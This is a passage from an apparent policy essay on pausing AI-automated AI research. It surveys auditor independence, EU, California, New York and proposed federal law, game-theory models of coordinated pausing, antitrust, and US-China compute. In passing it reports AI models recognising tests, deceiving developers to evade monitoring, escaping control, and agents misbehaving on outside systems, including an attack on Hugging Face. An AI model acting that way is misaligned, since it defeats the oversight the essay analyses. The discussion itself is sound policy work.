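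A pause in AI research would differ in several ways. The biologists stopped particular experiments and continued their other work, whereas automated research is part of almost everything a frontier AI company does. The US government could stop most of the virus research by withholding grants, but the leading AI companies don't depend on grants. Rival laboratories could lose credit for a discovery during a pause, while AI companies could lose customers and investors, and their governments worry about losing a lead to other countries.

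Later experiments suggested that most recombinant DNA work was far less dangerous than people had feared, and NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Unlike the bacteria in that work, AI models may become more capable while scientists review them. Tests of one model may not apply to the next, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The gain-of-function review took 38 months, long enough for a developer outside a pause to build six new generations of models if each took six months.

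Asilomar is still a useful model for how to resume. The scientists restarted the less dangerous experiments first and developed better precautions for the others, rather than waiting for proof that all of them were safe. An AI company could similarly resume low-risk research tasks before letting a model help design its successor.

### Capture, secrecy and pressure to approve

Under the accord, each company chooses and hires its own auditor. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Her question is still a good one, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset the client.

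Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. To test a remedy, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a field experiment. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to record a polluting factory as compliant, and that the factories polluted less.

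AI companies could pay into a similar fund, with an agency choosing the auditor and a second team repeating some tests. Random assignment would work less well with only a few qualified evaluators, and a judgement about a model's aims is much harder to repeat than a pollution reading. But paying auditors from the fund would still remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

Embedded evaluators could also grow too close to the people they work beside. In 2009, a report by the finance professor David Beim, commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. American nuclear regulators try to prevent this by limiting resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators could rotate much sooner, and contracts could bar them from taking a job at a company shortly after reviewing it.

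Secrecy makes capture harder to notice. In September 2026 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier AI and argued that officials should develop it transparently (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full report could help thieves break in or show competitors how to speed up their research. But the standard and the reasons for a decision rarely need the same protection. The evaluators could decide what to redact, after hearing the company's objections, and send the complete report to a second reviewer with security clearance.

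Reviewers would need more experts than they have now. Suppose six companies each submitted a new model every two months, and each review took ten people six weeks. That would require about 47 full-time specialists, or twice as many if each company submitted a model every month. Either would be a small staff for a government agency, but the specialists could earn far more at the companies they would be reviewing. According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it would be very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models.

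Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls on governments to invest in testing expertise and secure infrastructure, and to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft, which didn't sign the accord, wants governments to use the industry's expertise from the start but keep authority over the requirements. That would ease the shortage, although an agency that relies on companies to explain its own tests may find it hard to contradict them. AI could also do some of the work, but METR's experience with the Hugging Face investigation suggests that people would still have to check its work carefully.

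Even well-qualified reviewers may rush to meet a deadline. American drug regulators have worked to target dates since the 1990s, when drug companies began paying fees to fund faster reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The Food and Drug Administration disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers short of time may approve products they would otherwise have studied longer. People reviewing an AI system could face the same temptation when a pause is losing a company millions of dollars a day. That is a good reason to let the pause continue when a deadline passes and to make sure that reviewers' pay never depends on approval.

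## What the law now lets governments stop

An agency can decide when a pause ends only if it has the power to impose one. As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, California or New York clearly lets a government stop a company from using a model for AI research on the grounds that the model is good at it. The EU can take a model off the market, and its code of practice lists automated research as a source of risk, but lawyers disagree about whether EU rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally. California and New York mostly require developers to publish and report information.

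### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The company providing such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the law. Companies that sign it must consider whether a model could automate AI research, and may continue developing or using it only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. These duties begin during development if the company intends to sell the model in Europe.

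The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can test a model, require the company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could plausibly withdraw a model partly because of its research ability, but stopping the company's own staff from using it would be much harder.

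*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out several ways the Act might cover internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer might therefore be covered if it gave engineers in its Dublin office access to an unreleased model. "Placing on the market" could also include making a model available within the company's own business, because the Act doesn't require payment. Finally, the Act can apply when people in the EU use a system's output.

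The EU AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. It is unclear how courts will interpret the phrase "in the Union", and a company could keep its research model in San Francisco. The Act's preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research model qualifies because its current products work without it, but the Commission could reply that the research produces the next product.

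The third obstacle is the research exemption. The Act doesn't apply to a model developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate exemption covers research, testing and development on a model before the company releases it or puts it into service. Pistillo concludes that testing a new model is probably exempt, but that the Act could apply once the company starts using it, unless the model is only for scientific research.

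On that reading, a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify for the exemption. But a company could reserve one model for AI research and claim the exemption for it. The dispute would then be over whether building a commercial product counts as scientific research. If the company won, the Act would exempt the kind of model that a pause on automated research is meant to stop.

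Even if the EU AI Act covers systems used only inside the company that developed them, the Commission might have little power to stop that use. The Act doesn't list AI research as a high-risk use, so it would place few requirements on an internal research system. The Commission's strongest powers over general-purpose models concern whether they can be on the market, and withdrawing a model from the market doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it.

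### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow it closely, takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as in California |
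| What they assess or report | Systemic risks and serious incidents | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours |
| What officials can order | Fixes, limits on sale, or withdrawal from the market | No halt; the attorney general can sue for penalties | No halt; the attorney general can sue for penalties |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

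SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models that only their staff use, and must normally send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping control, so being good at AI research doesn't by itself make a model a catastrophic risk.

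The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban.

California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. This gives some legal force to voluntary promises such as OpenAI's commitment to halt development at its Critical level. But a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and the company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

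The compute threshold may be a bigger problem. By Anthropic's count, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations. If regulators count operations the same way, SB 53 would not require individual reports on some of the best models in the world. The developer would still have to follow the law for any model above the threshold.

California's governor has ordered a study, due November 16, of a "kill switch" for frontier AI, according to coverage cited in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The order suggests that the state doesn't think it has a kill switch yet.

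The US government has no general power to license frontier models, though it has used export controls to hold some back. Export controls mainly restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor way to stop its American owner from using it for research. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop or use it without offering it to the public, although the Chinese government has other ways to stop them.

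### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the House in July.

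The secretary could issue a provisional order immediately, without a court's approval, if there was no time for the company to respond first. The order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it as often as necessary, but only with a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

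This power would let the government stop research use, but it differs from a pause that lasts until someone shows the model is safe. The government would have to keep proving that the model was dangerous, and the company could resume if an order expired. The secretary would also have to lift the order once the model no longer presented an imminent risk, even if nobody had shown that it was safe more broadly.

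The bill's requirement that a risk be imminent is the main difficulty in applying it to models that can do AI research. A model might be harmless today but able to help build a dangerous successor within a year. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", and a court could reasonably decide that a danger a year away is neither. The secretary might have a stronger case by arguing that continued development would let a later model escape control, since the bill covers risks from development as well as use. The bill does not make the ability to do AI research a separate ground for intervention.

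An order suspending a model would automatically cover modified versions of it and later models trained in substantial part on its output. This would stop a company from evading the order by training a near-copy. But the order would not clearly cover a successor whose training code the suspended model had written.

The bill would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would examine both released models and internal use, and would report at least every six months. Officials would have to confirm that each evaluator was independent of the industry and had adequate methods, and they could revoke its licence. Evaluators would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This could make them easier to recruit but would remove one reason for them to be careful.

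The standard would require only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure several major diseases could use this standard to defend a risk that most people would find appalling.

The bill also uses the 10^26 threshold, and officials could raise it but not lower it as training becomes more efficient.

The earlier version from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its effect on state law made it worse than nothing.

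The July bill would override state rules on only three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. But it has no expiry date, and it would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California's proposed SB 27, which would impose a waiting period before research use, might largely survive because the July bill doesn't cover limits on use.

The July bill also counts a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring as a critical safety incident, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the June draft omitted this kind of deception.

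### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its compute threshold of 10^25 operations is lower than the FRONTIER Act's, and it would require outside evaluations every 180 days. The bill would also make blocking a model much harder.

The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale in the FRONTIER Act. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft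 doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an administration could use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly to protect itself from that. But a company could keep using a dangerous model while the department prepared its case. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because courts generally could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. An order that took effect at once, with a hearing before a judge within a few days, would address both problems better than either text does.

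Evaluators would register with the department but certify their own qualifications. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) cites Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's June policy framework had proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping".

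The draft would override state rules on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This draft would probably threaten SB 27 more, since a ban on research use closely resembles a partial suspension. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that any override of state law should be "surgical".

Hashim praises the draft's security rules and its provisions on failed containment and automated AI R&D, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company's own ideas about pacing were too new to have become legislative text (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has promised to rewrite the draft's wording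 on state law.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay asks for considerably more than the draft. In June he had already wanted mandatory testing for the risks of automated R&D, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The new proposal has five parts:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.
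2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators check the company's safety practices.
4. A waiting period delays the use of much more capable models for AI research.
5. The government paces the frontier more generally.

Amodei presents these as an outline, so they leave open many details that a bill would have to settle.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's principles |
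|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who blocks it | Commerce secretary, with court review later | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What they can block | Development, release and internal use | Release or use | Release, internal training and internal deployment |
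| Who approves evaluators | Commerce Department | Evaluators certify themselves | Government licenses outside testers |
| Specific rule for AI research | None | Provisions on automated R&D risks | Waiting period |
| State law | Overrides three subjects | Overrides the same subjects and bars states from suspending models | States can go further in most areas |

"Unacceptable" is a better test than "imminent" for this problem, because it would let a government act while the danger was still one or two model generations away. But it also gives officials more room to make bad or political decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still wants the government to have the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge the risks of their own work.

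Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" for state law. That is hard to reconcile with the September draft. Either Amodei changed his mind, or the company was willing to accept a weaker bill than its chief executive thought necessary.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who prefers product liability to an approval regime, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. A large company may welcome expensive rules if smaller competitors can't afford them. Anthropic already does some of what Amodei wants the law to require, so other companies would have to catch up with practices that Anthropic chose for itself.

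Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The argument that regulation would hurt small competitors doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act very well, because the Act's most expensive duty applies only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, far more than any ordinary startup. A waiting period would also hold back the leading companies most, since they have the strongest models to use for research.

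A company just below a threshold could have a reason to stop growing, and a licensing agency could come to depend on the companies for its expertise. These risks are good reasons to let officials choose the evaluators and to publish the standards, but they don't justify having no blocking power.

The leaked draft is better evidence for Sacks than the November plan is, though it suggests the opposite problem. The parts of Anthropic's bill that critics found most suspicious made it harder for the government to restrain Anthropic. Congress should be wary of a company that helps write its own rules, but the danger may be that the rules are too weak.

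### Liability after harm

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit could matter for internal deployment because the attack happened during an internal test. If California won on that claim, developers would have a strong reason to think they owe outsiders reasonable care even before releasing a system.

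A court might also order a company to change how it tests or uses its models, which would go beyond what SB 53 lets officials do. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so the public might learn more about the safeguards from the case than from a redacted safety report.

Liability law can apply without anyone defining AI research or choosing a compute threshold. But a claim normally requires a harm that someone can trace to the company, and a case can take years.

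Liability also works badly for very large harms. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and its research has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. If it cared only about money, it would spend at most $5 billion to prevent the damage, a tenth of what prevention would be worth to everyone. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might also be no court to hear the case.

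Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that regulation should add to existing liability, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. The House of Representatives bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so ordinary negligence suits could probably continue. Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model. Under that draft, a state might still win damages after an accident but be unable to have the model stopped.

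## Why stopping alone is costly for a company or a country

Unless a law binds every developer, a company that stops using AI for AI research has to expect some competitors to continue. They may take its customers and staff, and one of them may build a dangerous system anyway. Governments have the same worry about rival countries. Whether it makes sense to stop depends on what each side could gain by continuing alone and how likely it thinks the other is to stop.

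### A game with two players

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to stop or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's result and then B's, in points that combine profit and safety.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B stops, company A gets 5 points by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 point by continuing and none by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

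Now suppose racing ahead alone is worth only 2 points to a company, because it might well lose control of its own system.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now stop if B stops, and continue if B continues. If *p* is the probability that B stops, A can expect 3*p* points from stopping and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from continuing, so it should stop when *p* is above 50%. More generally, if racing ahead alone is worth *v* points, A should stop when

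p > 1 / (4 − v)

If *v* is 0, stopping is the better choice for A when it is at least 25% sure that B will stop too. If *v* is 2.9, A has to be at least 91% sure. Once *v* reaches 3, stopping isn't the better choice even if A is certain that B will stop.

Companies also make this decision more than once. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each company stops for as long as the other does, but never stops again once the other cheats. With a 50% chance of another round each time, the game lasts two rounds on average. A company that keeps stopping can expect 6 points, and one that cheats at once gets 5 and then an average of 1 more, which is also 6. If the chance of another round is higher, a company can expect more points from stopping than from cheating. But this works only if the companies can see who has cheated, and if no single round decides the outcome. A company that expected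 recursive self-improvement (RSI) to give it an unbeatable lead would treat the next round as the last.

### Conitzer's analysis of starting RSI

Conitzer uses a similar game to study the decision to start RSI. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally. The result also depends on how much danger a second project adds. If each project carries a separate risk, the expected damage adds up. If RSI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, a second project adds no expected damage. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between. The table applies the model to both extremes and to a case where the second project adds half as much damage as the first.

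| Damage *r* | Second project adds the full damage | Adds half | Adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both gain if both start | Both gain | Both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither should start | Depends on trust | Depends on trust |
| 3 | Neither should start | Neither should start | Depends on trust |

When the damage from each project adds up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is above 1, a player who starts loses more than they gain by starting, whatever the other player does. So someone who thinks RSI is extremely dangerous can't also say that self-interest forces every company to start, unless one more project would add little to the danger.

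Some people argue that a rival will start recursive self-improvement anyway, so they might as well get the benefits. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one candle could burn down the whole house. If one neighbour is lighting candles anyway, the other won't save the house by refusing to light one. Conitzer thinks it is crazy to end up in this situation, but suggests that people might get there gradually. The neighbours were used to small, harmless candles, and then the shops began to sell only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

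In this version of the game, a player should stop if the chance that the other stops is above 1/*r*. This threshold is 67% when *r* is 3/2 and 10% when *r* is 10. The more dangerous RSI is, the less confident a player needs to be that the other will stop.

The two players may disagree about *r*, however. Jensen Huang regards RSI as ordinary engineering, so he would presumably put *r* close to zero and start regardless of what anyone else did. A company that knew this would have no reason to expect him to hold off if it did.

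Conitzer concludes that people should be able to coordinate on not starting, and that nobody understands the risks well enough to call RSI safe. At a workshop in October, Conitzer and others tried to list the conditions for going ahead. Their suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they were imagining different outcomes: a stronger version of today's AI, AI that acts independently in the physical world, or AI whose reasoning people can't follow at all. Each outcome would imply a very different *r*.

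### The 2023 plan for stopping together

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for companies to stop at the same time:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers find out and pause similar work too.
4. The developer investigates and adds safeguards, while keeping the model contained.
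5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

The pause would cover training, deployment and the publication of related research, and companies would restrict access to similar models they had already released. The paper focused mainly on abilities such as hacking and designing biological weapons, and it did not set the thresholds. A pause on automated research could follow the same steps with a different test.

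Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or a law. They consider the shared auditor a good compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. Under the contract, a company that broke the agreement would pay a penalty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a penalty worth more than 2 points would make stopping the better choice whatever the other company did. But a company that expected to win a race to superintelligence might pay any penalty a contract could impose.

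Developers outside a pausing scheme are a problem for every version of it, except perhaps one required by law. Alaga and Schuett warn that a single outside developer might be enough to cause severe harm. They also point out that if companies used different auditors, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Three years later, the leading companies have no pausing agreement.

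### What became of promises to pause alone

In the same month, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a promise to pause even if other companies did not. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Anthropic had hoped the policy would start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. It also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act.

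That mostly didn't happen, and Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the evidence was often ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time a laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. Second, governments became more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. According to a RAND report it cites, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

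An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth much.

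The February policy replaced the old promise with ones that depend on competitors. Anthropic sets out three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
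| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Such races may be the usual situation, since the leading American companies are so close together. The policy makes sense when the decision to stop depends on trust between companies. But if every company adopted it and none could show the others that its models were safe, no company would have to stop.

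Anthropic could still pause, and in November it put off pretraining its next model. The delay didn't seem to worry investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is very different from an open-ended pause. Anthropic is also giving up some capability work. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, noted that it is moving a significant number of researchers from that work to alignment and safety.

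Racing can also slow a company down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. A company that avoided such problems by going more slowly might fall less far behind than it feared.

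### Whether a careful company should stop first

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a strategy he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), in which safety-minded companies stop and their employees quit, whatever their competitors do. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he says his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he doubts that a global pause will happen. If it doesn't, he wants careful companies to be ahead so that they can stop near the most dangerous point and use their lead to work on safety, which a company that has already stopped can't do.

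In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that people should prepare for a global pause failing, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even then, and thinks resignations clearly do raise awareness. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the more basic objection that a plan to get ahead now and be careful later works out much the same as a plan to win the race. Every company can think of itself as the responsible one, and if they all follow that reasoning, they all speed up.

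In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products rather than dismissing them, and resumes if the pause doesn't lead others to stop. This limits what the lab can lose. A lab with a three-month lead that waited six weeks in vain would still have about half its lead.

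Irving argues that promising to stop once others do is no easier for a company than stopping first, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that stops first can also define the pause to fit its own teams and let others improve the definition later. Irving's plan for a six-week pause seems better than waiting for everyone or stopping forever, though a rival might use the six weeks to get ahead.

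### The antitrust problem

Alexander's second choice, a pause among the careful companies, could be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If labs promised each other not to use their best models for research, that could look like an agreement to hold back a product.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

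The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed with each other to slow down. Each company is allowed to slow down on its own, even if all of them do so for the same reasons, and American courts generally let competitors lobby together for new laws. Public calls for regulation are therefore much safer than a private deal on when to start the next training run. But the threat of a lawsuit can still discourage companies from talking, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

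Good intentions may do little to protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe buildings. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow a technology down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

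Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could instead sign a separate contract with an auditor or an industry body, although they say they aren't antitrust experts. This may not solve the antitrust problem, because courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with one middleman as a single agreement between the competitors who signed them.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Regulators could tell companies, for example, that they may share test results and safety methods but not prices or product plans. Guidance would help less with an agreement to stop research, which restricts competition much more directly. The Defense Production Act may offer another way, because it allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements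 between companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020. A law requiring every developer to pause would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

### How far ahead the United States is

An American law can bind every American company but not Chinese ones. Amodei says the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a complete American halt could use up the lead within a year.

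The American lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack puts it at about nine to one. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts it at about ten to one and growing. If China's computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the leading companies' chip supply has recently, it would take about 22 months to reach the current American level. In July 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS expected the gap in capability to widen too if export controls increasingly kept advanced chips from China.

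Parrack argues that pacing is feasible because a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so at equal capability the American lab might work about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with well under a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It could also use twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese lab and still have over 40% left.

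These numbers can be used to check Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap capability research at 15% of a company's computing power. If the Chinese lab spent 66% of its computing power on such research, as their uncapped American company does, the American lab would need about 19% to keep up. At 15%, it would be slightly slower than the Chinese lab, and the American lead would shrink, but much more slowly than under a full halt.

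Computing power also runs AI workers. Parrack expects that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China used half its computing power for research and one American lab used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else.

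One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power when the United States couldn't. If four American companies shared their country's computing power equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. By the same rule, each company's research would be about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project's, instead of 1.9 times, so the American companies would have less room to slow down.

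Export controls might also fail, and this objection seems more serious because the whole argument depends on the gap in chips. In Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, America's position in 2028 likewise depends on tighter controls and on stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. The last objection is that the United States might fall behind by accident. A government that deliberately gave up part of its lead would need to know how big the lead was, and China might not reveal its best models.

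Parrack's argument supports slowing AI research rather than stopping it. A country with a large stock of chips can't stay ahead for long if nobody there is allowed to use them to improve AI.

### How an American slowdown affects China

Slower American research would also set Chinese developers back somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to distill from. Lifland and colleagues add that any American models or research methods that Chinese developers stole would be worse too.

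Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, both countries are moving at the same speed, and half of China's progress comes from copying. The United States then halves its speed for a year. If China's own research continued as before but copying brought in half as much, China would make nine months of progress instead of 12. The American lead would shrink to six months, whereas it would shrink to three if copying didn't slow. The real share of China's progress that comes from copying is unknown, and copying becomes less useful as the follower catches up. Better security would protect more of the lead, and Parrack considers time to improve it one of the main benefits of pacing.

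Lifland thinks no American slowdown could last long enough without an agreement with China, and would pause early partly to show that the United States is serious about reaching one. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best if America has first secured its advantage in computing power. These approaches may conflict, since China could see a pause as either a sign of good faith or a chance to gain ground. A limited pause that ends if China doesn't respond, like the one Irving proposes for companies, would test China's reaction without giving up much.

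### Whether AI development would resume in a worse position

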